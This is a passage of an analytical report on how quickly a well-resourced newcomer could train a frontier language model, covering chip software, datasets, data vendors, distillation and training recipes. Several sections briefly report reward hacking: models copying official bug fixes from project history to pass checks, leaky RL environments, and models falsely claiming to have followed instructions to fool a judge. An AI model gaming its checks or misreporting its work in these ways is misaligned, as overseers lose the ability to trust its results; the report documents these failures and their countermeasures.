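DeepSeek has moved more slowly. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its software components, and in December it added the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the chips. It reportedly plans to train its next major model, V5, on Huawei's newer Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to a Chinese newspaper and unnamed industry sources, and Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) gives the date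 as 2027. If the plan holds, DeepSeek, one of China's strongest laboratories, will have taken about two years to get from its first reported attempt to a full training run. It may have chosen to take much of that time, since it could still train on Nvidia chips.

Opinions on the software differ. In June, Feng wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (2026) that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at running models but struggling with training. By October, Shan and Patel wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that Huawei's software was mature and that they expected DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. The runs at Meituan and China Telecom support the more favourable view, but neither shows how long a team new to Ascend would need.

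### How many months a newcomer would lose

A competent team with Nvidia chips and no training software of its own would probably lose one to three months. This estimate is based on indirect evidence, because nobody has timed such a team. The strongest evidence is the small gap between DeepSeek's private software and Nvidia's free library. Most of the remaining work would be choosing a layout, testing it on more and more chips, and fixing what breaks.

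Two cases collected by Epoch AI suggest an upper limit on how long it takes to write training software. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Both groups had to work out the method as well as write the software, so the software alone should have taken less time. But the companies that followed OpenAI already had training systems, and AlphaFold 2 was far smaller than a frontier language model.

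The delay might not lengthen the project. In the earlier example, half of the unprepared owner's staff have arrived by month three and experiments begin in month six, which leaves three months for the pretraining software. The team could build its reinforcement-learning system during the six-month final run. If the team chose a new model design that needed its own kernels, the pretraining software would probably take longer than three months.

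With unfamiliar chips, the software could easily delay the whole project. It seems plausible that a team starting on Ascend today with Huawei's help would need six months to a year to get the software working. If experiments had to wait for it, that would add roughly three to nine months to the 21-month schedule. This range is much less certain. DeepSeek reportedly tried for about half a year in 2025 and failed, but a team starting now could use the kernels that Huawei, DeepSeek and the Shenzhen engineers have written since. Without Huawei's help, the team might need much longer.

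## Training data: collected, bought and copied from other models

A pretraining run like DeepSeek-V3's uses about 15 trillion tokens, and a newcomer can download that much cleaned text for free. Post-training needs far less data, but experts have to write much of it, and developers rarely share theirs.

### Turning web pages into training text

Most open datasets start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. A raw page contains menus, advertisements and computer code, so a program first extracts the main text. Simple rules then discard pages that are too short, repeat themselves or are in the wrong language.

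Next, the software removes duplicates. The same news story may appear on thousands of sites, and training on every copy wastes compute and tends to make the model memorise the story. The software breaks each page into short overlapping runs of words, computes a compact fingerprint from them, and drops pages whose fingerprints nearly match. Removing too many duplicates can make the dataset worse. When Hugging Face built its FineWeb dataset in 2024, it first removed duplicates across all the crawls at once. The text left from the oldest crawls was worse than the text it had removed, so it removed duplicates within each crawl separately instead.

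Another program then scores every remaining page for quality, and the team keeps the best. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project by university and company researchers, measured how much this filter matters. Participants used the same model design, training code and amount of compute, and could change only the data, which came from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. In one experiment, the researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each, using filters that differed in the examples of good text they had learned from and in how much they kept. The score is an average over 22 tests, scaled so that guessing earns zero.

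| Examples of good text | Share of pages kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that Reddit users had linked to | 10% | 34.7 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| A mixture like the one used for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 |
| Chatbot answers and popular Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 |
| Chatbot answers and popular Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 |
| Chatbot answers and popular Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 |

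The best filter beat the worst by more than six points with the same model and compute. Chatbot answers resemble exam answers, so some of the gain may come from matching the tests. But the advantage held up in a longer run. A model of the same size, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the project's final dataset, scored 64% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, beating the previous best model with open data by 6.6 points while using 40% less compute.

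The team also has to decide how much of each kind of text to include. Meta's mixture for Llama 3 was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages.

Many developers now have a model reword good pages, so that they can train on the same facts several times without repeating the same sentences. Moonshot tested this for Kimi K2, its 2025 model. Training ten times on the original text gave a score of 23.8% on a test of factual questions, while training once on each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%. Rewriting takes little of a large cluster's time. A model with 30 billion active parameters needs about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to write ten trillion tokens, and 35,000 GB300s could do that in 19 hours at 10% utilisation.

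### What a newcomer can download

| Dataset | Released by | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (2024) | Hugging Face | 15 trillion | English web pages, lightly filtered |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | DataComp-LM | 3.8 trillion | English web pages, strictly filtered |
| Nemotron-CC (2024) | Nvidia | 6.3 trillion | Web pages, including 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text |
| FinePDFs (2025) | Hugging Face | 3 trillion | Text from PDF documents |
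| Dolma 3 (2025) | Ai2, a US research institute | 9.3 trillion | Web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers |

Adding these figures together would count many pages more than once, because most of the datasets draw on the same crawls. Developers can extend the supply by repeating text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes through the same text work almost as well as new text. Four passes through DCLM-Baseline come to about 15 trillion tokens.

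So a newcomer aiming at a fixed level from a year or two ago can skip the crawling, extraction and deduplication, most of the filtering, and many of the experiments. The FineWeb team trained more than 70 trial models, which took about 80,000 H100-hours. The newcomer still has to choose a mixture, add recent pages and other languages, and remove test questions that would inflate its scores. Two or three months should be enough, instead of the eight in the earlier schedule.

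A newcomer trying to train a frontier model might well need all eight. The example Grok 4-sized run used 83 trillion tokens, several times what the open datasets hold after strict filtering. The rest would have to come from the newcomer's own crawling, licensed books and archives, private code, and a lot of rewritten text.

Governments can do almost nothing to take back the open datasets, because fifteen trillion tokens of plain text occupy about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

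### Demonstrations, grades and practice tasks

The simplest post-training data is a demonstration, in which an expert writes out how to do a task and the model learns to imitate it. Experts can also grade the model's answers or pick the better of two, and developers then train the model to produce more answers like the ones the experts preferred.

In the past two years, developers have spent heavily on reinforcement-learning environments. An environment is a simulated workspace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which the model practises tasks. Each task has an instruction and an automatic check. For example, the instruction might be to build a table of revenue by region, and the check compares the model's table with a correct one. In programming, the environment is often a copy of a software project with a bug, and the check is whether the project's tests pass after the model tries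 to fix it.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI, who worried most about models that pass the check without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a software bug may find the official fix in the project's later history and copy it. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments released with one of Xiaomi's models leaked information in this way.

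Tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model. If all attempts at a task fail or all succeed, the software has nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. Interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested retiring a task once the model passed it about 70% of the time. A newcomer with a weaker model can't just buy the tasks the leaders are using now, because many would be too hard.

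The US prices below come from Barber and Denain and from SemiAnalysis. The Chinese prices come from *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about China's data companies on Huxiu, a Chinese business news site.

| Item | Typical price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Faithful copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
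| Record of a user's actions, in China | 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $140–430) | Huxiu |
| Record of a complete piece of office work, in China | About 10,000 yuan ($1,400) | Huxiu |

Exclusive use of an environment costs four or five times as much as shared use. Vendors can sell a non-exclusive environment to several laboratories, so a newcomer can pay less for one that the leaders may already have tested.

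Cheap tasks can be a false economy. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the cost of using one:

*500,000 tokens per attempt × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480*

If a developer uses the task in five runs, the compute costs $2,400, which is more than the price of most tasks. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the same arithmetic applies to any task that needs long attempts.

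Even a small order of training tasks can noticeably improve a model. Mercor, a US data company, said in September 2026 that it had trained an open-weight Qwen model on 1,928 tasks written by specialists, and that the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27% (EconoTimes, *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, 2026). Mercor was testing its own product. At the usual prices, 1,928 tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. A frontier developer needs tasks in many more fields, and *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each leading laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on data companies. Even so, an owner who has paid $1.9 billion for racks can afford a useful amount of data.

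Delivery can be quick if the vendor already has the people. Mercor had 256 bankers, consultants and lawyers each spend five to ten days building one set of simulated companies with internal files and working software. Checking the work is the slow part. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts were fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and that contractors might secretly let a chatbot do the job.

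A buyer who can't check the quality of training data is likely to waste money. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several subcontractors, leaving the people who did the work with 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. About 5% of the data was careful work, and the rest was padding. Large Chinese developers now test each vendor's data in small training runs and permanently drop vendors whose data doesn't help. A newcomer would need its own cluster and researchers before it could run such tests.

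### Chinese laboratories and their American suppliers

In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Dagher (2026) objects that US companies such as Surge AI and Mercor supply both American and Chinese laboratories. He writes that the top six Chinese laboratories spend over $500 million a year with US data companies, and he wants the US government to stop these sales.

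The figure of about $500 million comes from a Forbes article of 5 August 2026. Forbes heard it from two data-company entrepreneurs, who said they had it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data services in general and does not separate out reinforcement-learning environments. *The $500M Side Door*, Roko's Basilisk's newsletter summary of the article, describes the executives' numbers as estimates of the market's size. Nobody has published accounts or invoices that add up to $500 million.

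The sales that Forbes attributed to individual companies total much less than $500 million. It reported that AfterQuery has at least $50 million a year in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and that Chinese laboratories account for about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue. *揭秘Mercor* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from model developers, so its Chinese sales are probably around $25 million a year. Surge, Turing and smaller vendors would have to account for the other $425 million or so, which is possible because Surge alone had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024. But Huxiu's November article puts the whole Chinese budget for high-end data at between 1 and 2 billion yuan, or roughly $150–290 million, though the two figures may cover different kinds of data. Spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars is plausible, but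 $500 million is a third-hand estimate.

There is better evidence that US vendors sell training data to Chinese laboratories. In November, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, linked nine US vendors to work for Chinese laboratories and reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold programming environments to Alibaba. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge's environments did much to improve models from Moonshot and Z.ai. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor will open an Asian office next year, partly to win Chinese customers. However, bayesiansapien's *Lambert* (2026) summarises an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited Chinese laboratories last spring and found that they built their reinforcement-learning data instead of buying it. Laboratories may do both, and they have reasons not to discuss their purchases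 with a visiting American.

Dagher proposes extending a Justice Department programme that already bars the bulk sale of Americans' personal data to China. The new rule would forbid sales to listed Chinese developers and require vendors to find out who owns each of their other customers and what that customer plans to train. It would not cover publicly available datasets. Dagher expects enforcement to be manageable because the vendors have few customers and tens of thousands of contractors, any of whom could report a violation for a reward. According to King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants vendors to choose between Chinese customers and US government contracts. China's commerce ministry has reportedly consulted its own companies about limiting exports of their training data.

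The data consultant Sean Cai told Forbes that a ban would hurt open-source developers in the United States, because only two or three laboratories can afford to build their own expert networks. Chinese buyers would also have other suppliers. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, writes that Appen, an old Australian data company, increasingly works for Chinese developers. China's own data companies began to attract large investments six to twelve months after the American ones did. Dagher accepts that some data would still get through but argues that raising China's costs is worthwhile. That seems right, but a ban would mostly affect new custom orders. It would not affect environments that Chinese laboratories already have and can reuse for later models, and a Gulf state building its first model could still buy.

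### Distillation

A developer can also get training data by collecting a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Training a model on these answers is called distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distils its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger ones.

Training on a stronger model's answers transfers the skills they demonstrate, such as how to break down a mathematical problem or when to use a tool. It teaches little about subjects the questions didn't cover. The answers don't contain the stronger model's weights, so the developer still needs a pretrained model to train on them.

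DeepSeek measured the benefit of training on another model's output in its January 2025 report on R1. It trained two copies of an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, and scored 47% on a school mathematics competition. The other was trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. It scored 72.6% and took much less computing to train.

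Copying from other models helps a follower more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. The leader can distil its own best model into cheaper ones, but that model must first gain new skills through reinforcement learning or expert work. Copying helps the follower less as it closes the gap, as in Gan's model of a pause.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, which broke its terms of service:

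| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |

OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints about Chinese developers. The 16 million exchanges with Claude were far too few to replace pretraining data. If the average answer had 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. But 16 million answers is a lot of post-training data, twenty times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. DeepSeek's own share was too small to explain much of its progress, unless it chose the questions very well or used Claude mainly to grade its own models' answers.

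Helen Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that there was strong evidence of distillation, but that several other factors were at least as important to China's progress (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). These included the inventiveness of Chinese researchers and other ways of obtaining American secrets. In one recent case, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, much of it probably useful for training. Toner added that public information doesn't show how much distillation contributes, and that heavy-handed attempts to prevent it would block legitimate customers. She favoured helping companies share information about misuse of all kinds.

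US law doesn't clearly forbid distillation. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that it was unclear whether laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage applied. Senators had introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act that month, which Lohn thought might help make distillation explicitly illegal but might not be strong enough to stop it. By September, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, the White House was considering banning businesses from using Chinese models, and Congress had stepped up its inquiries into companies that used them. These measures would reduce Chinese developers' sales but would not prevent them from training on American models' answers.

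The dispute may matter less to a newcomer than it seems, because the newcomer can distil an open-weight model on its own chips, where no company can cut off its access. An open-weight model is a good enough teacher if the newcomer is aiming for a fixed level of capability.

### Whether a lack of data holds a newcomer back

Dagher calls high-quality data the scarcest ingredient in AI training, and Barber and Denain call the supply of good tasks a key bottleneck. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that the need for data would slow but not stop an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. Such systems could invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, so a shortage of examples would no longer matter much.

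Forethought identifies two obstacles. Developers now use human experts to improve their data, but a system better than any expert would have to produce better data by itself. New techniques would also lack the millions of tutorials, discussions and programs from which models learned the old ones. Forethought thinks these obstacles would either lengthen each round of progress by a similar proportion or cause a single delay, so the rounds would still get shorter. For example, if three rounds would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months and each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months.

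This argument doesn't help a newcomer much, since a newcomer has no AI system that can do all its research and has to train with today's methods. Forethought finds it plausible that data could hold back progress before AI research is automated, which is the stage a newcomer is in. But the newcomer also avoids both problems Forethought describes, because human experts can still teach its model a great deal and other people have already written the tutorials. It can also learn from open datasets and stronger models, which the leaders didn't have at the same point. The bottleneck Dagher describes therefore affects the newcomer mainly in post-training, and more severely as it gets closer to the frontier.

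The schedule leaves time to deal with it. The unprepared owner begins post-training in month 18, about 15 months after half of its staff have arrived. In those months it can order tasks, reject the bad ones and hire people to check the rest. Only the final choice of tasks has to wait for the pretrained model, because the team can't know which tasks are too hard until the model has tried them. In the meantime, the team can practise on an open-weight model. If vendors are willing to sell, post-training data should add nothing to the 21-month schedule. An owner cut off from vendors and from other companies' models would have to recruit its own experts and would make more mistakes, which might lengthen post-training from three months to six.

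## Training recipes and the experiments behind them

Two teams with the same chips, software and data can end up with very different models if their training recipes differ. Two important settings are the learning rate, which controls how far the optimiser changes the weights at each step, and the batch size, which is how much text the model processes between weight changes. The team also has to decide when to shift the training data from general web pages towards more mathematics and code.

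Many training settings are public. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on its trillion-parameter model, gives a learning rate of 0.0002 for the first 10 trillion tokens, falling to 0.00002 over the next 5.5 trillion, with 67 million tokens in each batch. Anyone can copy these settings, but they may not suit another model.

### Why good settings change

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings for three models that the US startup Arcee AI built on the same basic design.

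| | Trinity Nano | Trinity Mini | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 6 billion | 26 billion | 400 billion |
| Active parameters | 1 billion | 3 billion | 13 billion |
| Experts used per token | 8 of 128 | 8 of 128 | 4 of 256 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |
| Tokens per batch | 17, then 34 million | 17, then 34 million | 101, then 134 million |

Some of the differences come from the hardware. Arcee doubled Nano's batch size when it moved the run from 256 chips to 512, because the smaller batch would have left the chips underused. It gave Trinity Large fewer but bigger active experts because that design trained faster.

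Other design choices depend on what the model is for. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, the parts of a layer that each compare tokens in a different way. Moonshot found that doubling the number of heads lowered the prediction error by only 0.5–1.2%, but increased the computation needed to run K2 on a long document by 83%. Moonshot wanted a model for long tasks, so it chose 64 heads.

Published ideas also fail for unclear reasons. Arcee tried a method of dividing text into longer tokens. The method cut the number of tokens in English text by 29%, but Arcee couldn't reproduce the improvement in model quality that others had reported.

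### Predicting a large run from small ones

Nobody can afford to try out hundreds of settings at full size. Developers instead train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they want. They measure the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted this scaling law:

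*loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / D<sup>0.28</sup>*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited training text.

DeepMind's largest language model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss, the 0.251, comes from training on too little text. For a model a quarter of the size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes roughly the same compute, the formula predicted 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. DeepMind trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. Epoch AI's researchers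 later refitted the data and got noticeably different constants, so the formula is more reliable for comparing designs than for predicting exact losses.

Scaling curves fitted to small training runs can predict the results of much larger ones. OpenAI said in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that it had predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Moonshot chose the number of attention heads in K2 using tests of at most 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP each, about 1/3,400 of the final run. It also fitted a scaling law for the number of experts. With eight experts active per token, a model with 384 experts reached the same loss as one with 64 using 59% of the compute.

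The recipe that does better in small runs can do worse in large ones if the two recipes improve at different rates. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in compute cuts recipe A's avoidable loss by 30% and recipe B's by 35%, but B starts with a higher loss.

| Compute of the run (FLOP) | Avoidable loss, recipe A | Avoidable loss, recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.90 | 1.00 |
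| 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.08 | 0.06 |

A team that tested only up to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and picked the recipe with the lower loss would choose A. But in a run the size of Grok 4's, B would match A's result with about an eighth of the compute. Teams therefore test at several sizes and compare how quickly each recipe's loss falls as compute increases.

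Scaling laws help to choose the model's size and shape, but the team must still choose other settings, such as the learning rate. Five learning rates, four batch sizes and three values of one other setting make 60 combinations. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Tensor Programs V* how to adjust a model's starting weights and learning rates so that the best settings for a narrow model also suit a wide one. With a common type of optimiser, the learning rate for most weights is divided by the increase in width, so a model 32 times as wide uses 1/32 of the rate. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning used 7% as much compute as training the large model.

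Arcee uses a different rule because it has a different optimiser. Its rule depends on the shape of each matrix, so a matrix that grows evenly in both directions keeps the same learning rate. Arcee found that the best rate carried over to wider models, although it chose a slightly lower peak rate for Trinity Large. Rules like these work well for width, but a team still has to test longer training and bigger batches.

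### How large runs fail

Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a 2022 model the size of GPT-3, is a rare day-by-day record of a troubled training run. The run took about two months on 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times. The loss also shot up repeatedly. Each time, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and tried again. They once tried a simpler optimiser mid-run, but switched back when progress stalled.

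Part of the trouble came from Meta's 16-bit number format, which rounds very small numbers to zero. To preserve small corrections, the software multiplied all the corrections by a large factor before storing them and divided them by it afterwards. It reduced the factor whenever a number became too big for the format. The engineers noticed that the factor collapsed towards zero when the loss diverged, and they learned to restart from checkpoints where the factor was still healthy.

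Developers now have better formats and remedies, but new methods can still cause new problems. Models learn more from each token with Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, than with the older standard, AdamW. Moonshot tested Muon on a model with 16 billion parameters, then ran into trouble above 100 billion, according to kexue.fm, a Chinese blog on the mathematics of machine learning. The problem was with attention scores, which determine how much one token draws on another. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the largest scores soon passed 1,000, a level that often leads to loss spikes and can ruin a training run.

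Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest score in each attention head after every step. If it exceeds 100, the software shrinks the two sets of weights that produce it:

*γ = 100 ÷ largest score; multiply each set of weights by √γ*

If the largest score is 400, γ is 0.25, so the software halves both sets, which brings the score back down to 100. K2's scores hit the cap early in the run, then settled into a normal range by themselves after about 30% of it. The run had no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens.

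An older remedy, which rescales the inputs to every attention score, doesn't work with the attention design that K2 took from DeepSeek. Arcee has a different attention design, so it could use the older remedy with Muon. A team that copied Muon from one report and attention layers from another might end up without a working remedy. Researchers are still finding side effects of Muon two years after its introduction, such as the one described in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026).

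Unbalanced experts caused Arcee's worst problem. In the first few runs of Trinity Large, the loss fell normally and the router spread tokens fairly evenly across the experts. Then the balance drifted, some experts collapsed, and the loss stopped falling. The engineers tried a lower learning rate and two small changes to the layers that keep numbers in range. Each helped for a while, and then the experts collapsed again.

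Like many developers, Arcee had copied a balancing method that gives each expert a bonus, which makes the router more or less likely to choose it. After every step, the software raises the bonus of underused experts and lowers that of overused ones by a fixed amount. Arcee suspected that the fixed amount made the bonuses overshoot and never settle, so its new method makes smaller changes when an expert's load is close to the target. An expert with 20% too many tokens gets 38% of the maximum change, and one with 1% too many gets 2%.

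Arcee had little time left, so it introduced this method and five other changes at once. The other changes included turning off 8-bit arithmetic, replacing expert layers with three ordinary ones, and stopping the model from reading across document boundaries. The next run was stable. Sirovatka and colleagues can't say which of the six changes made it stable, so a reader has to copy all of them or test which ones matter.

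The engineers also describe a bug that disabled one of the six safeguards. This safeguard was meant to stop the model's output scores from growing, but the software had set its strength to zero without warning. They noticed the growth during the run and switched the safeguard on at a hundredth of the planned strength, because anything stronger destabilised the model.

The order of the text also matters. Very long documents can fill part of a batch and pull the model towards one subject for several steps. Arcee wrote software that draws pieces at random from thousands of documents held open at once, and began using it in the last phase of the run. Step-to-step variation in loss fell by a factor of 2.4, but the data changed at the same time, so the software may not explain the whole drop.

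Kimi K3's 896 experts are even harder to balance. Moonshot's software calculates each bonus from the distribution of the router's scores instead of nudging it up or down. This removes a setting that is hard to tune in so large a model. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that K3's long chains of calculation also tend to produce huge intermediate values, so Moonshot added rescaling steps and a function that limits them. Kimi's launch announcement describes a version of Muon that treats each attention head separately.

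One of K3's changes shows that stability and speed are linked. Its attention method lets old information decay and, during training, divides by the accumulated decay. In the previous version, the result could grow too large for the 16-bit format, so the software used a slower calculation. According to study notes on Kimi K3, Moonshot limited the decay so that the result over a block of 16 tokens can't exceed e<sup>80</sup>, or about 5.5 × 10<sup>34</sup>. The format can hold up to about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, so the chips' fastest circuits can now do the whole calculation.

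### When reinforcement learning goes wrong

Reinforcement learning can also fail while the score rises, because the model may have learned to exploit the grader. Moonshot trained K2 to follow instructions that code can check, such as a word limit, and others that only another model can judge. A model can fool such a judge by claiming to have followed an instruction when it hasn't, so Moonshot added a separate check for these false claims.

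For creative writing and open questions, K2 compares its own answers and picks the better one, which could lead it to reward its own bad habits. To limit this, Moonshot wrote rules against known ways of gaming the comparison and kept retraining the judging side of the model on tasks with verifiable answers. The K2 report doesn't measure how much gaming remained.

Learning can also stop if the model settles too early on a narrow range of answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (*DAPO*, 2025) tried to match the 47% that DeepSeek's Qwen model had scored on the mathematics competition after reinforcement learning. Their first version reached only 30%, and its attempts at each problem were nearly identical, so the software had little to compare. They changed the learning rule so that unlikely words could gain probability faster, skipped problems that the model always solved or always failed, and changed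 how they scored overlong answers. With these and other changes, the score rose to 50%. They suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out important details, because other groups had also failed to match its result.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that progress follows an S-shaped curve:

*score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> ÷ C)<sup>B</sup>)*

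*C* is the compute used so far, *C<sub>mid</sub>* is the amount that gets the model halfway from its starting score to its ceiling, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. For example, if a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway after 10,000 chip-hours, with *B* equal to 1, it scores 40% at that point and 56% after 100,000 chip-hours. Continuing to 1,000,000 chip-hours adds only about three points. Some changes to the recipe raise the ceiling, while others only get the model there sooner. The researchers predicted the result of a 100,000 chip-hour run by fitting the curve to its early part.

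The whole study took more than 400,000 chip-hours. An owner of 35,000 chips could do that much work in about 33 days on 500 of them while the rest pretrained the model.

Moonshot used a more elaborate recipe for K3. It trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one. Training and testing used 51.2 million isolated practice computers in total. A newcomer can read the recipe in an afternoon but still has to build or adapt the system that runs it.

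### What developers publish

Labs differ greatly in what they disclose. OpenAI said in its GPT-4 report that it would not disclose the model's size, hardware, data or training method. Moonshot publishes far more, though *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the K3 report gives test scores for very long texts without the measurements that would show how the model's attention behaves on them.

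| Model | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Test scores, accuracy of predictions from small runs | Size, architecture, hardware, compute, data, methods |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Architecture, settings, chip-hours, weights | The cost of earlier research and experiments |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Architecture, optimiser, settings, results of small tests, weights | The training text and its proportions |
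| Trinity Large (2026) | Settings at three sizes, failed attempts, weights | The training text, the effect of each stability fix |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Architecture, balancing method, weights, six code repositories | Measurements of attention over long texts |

Other developers are using this material, some after testing it themselves. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model from a South Korean government programme. The model's developers chose 64 attention heads because of Moonshot's findings. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a trial of Moonshot's new attention method on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. The method cut the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by two to six points, so the developers adopted it.

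Failed experiments are the largest gap in the public record, so a newcomer who relies on it will repeat some of them. Arcee's account is useful because it is one of the few reports that list remedies that didn't work.

### How much secret methods are worth

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND, a US policy research organisation, examined how outsiders might obtain these methods (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, but that also counts better data. The estimate cited in the paper is also older and ends before the recent advances in reasoning models.

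Improvements may not all help a newcomer equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the same period. When they tested the main innovations on small models, these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from methods that help more as models grow, above all the move from older networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Small experiments are a poor test of such methods, as with recipe B in the earlier example. But the transformer has been public since 2017, so a newcomer can use it without having to discover it.

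The RAND researchers consulted 20 experts and listed 44 routes by which methods could leak, from stolen passwords to bribery and hidden microphones. Even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit some of these, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees. The experts worried most about people. Weights are large files that a company can lock away, but some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to overhear on a phone call or at a party. QK-Clip, for example, takes one sentence to explain. RAND's main remedy is to let each employee know only what the job requires, which becomes a burden at the highest levels of protection because researchers need to talk to each other.

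Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also stress that a stolen recipe is worth little, except perhaps to sell, to anyone without the compute, data and engineers to use it. A state with 35,000 idle chips already has the most expensive of the three, compute, so a good recipe would be worth more to it than to almost any other newcomer.

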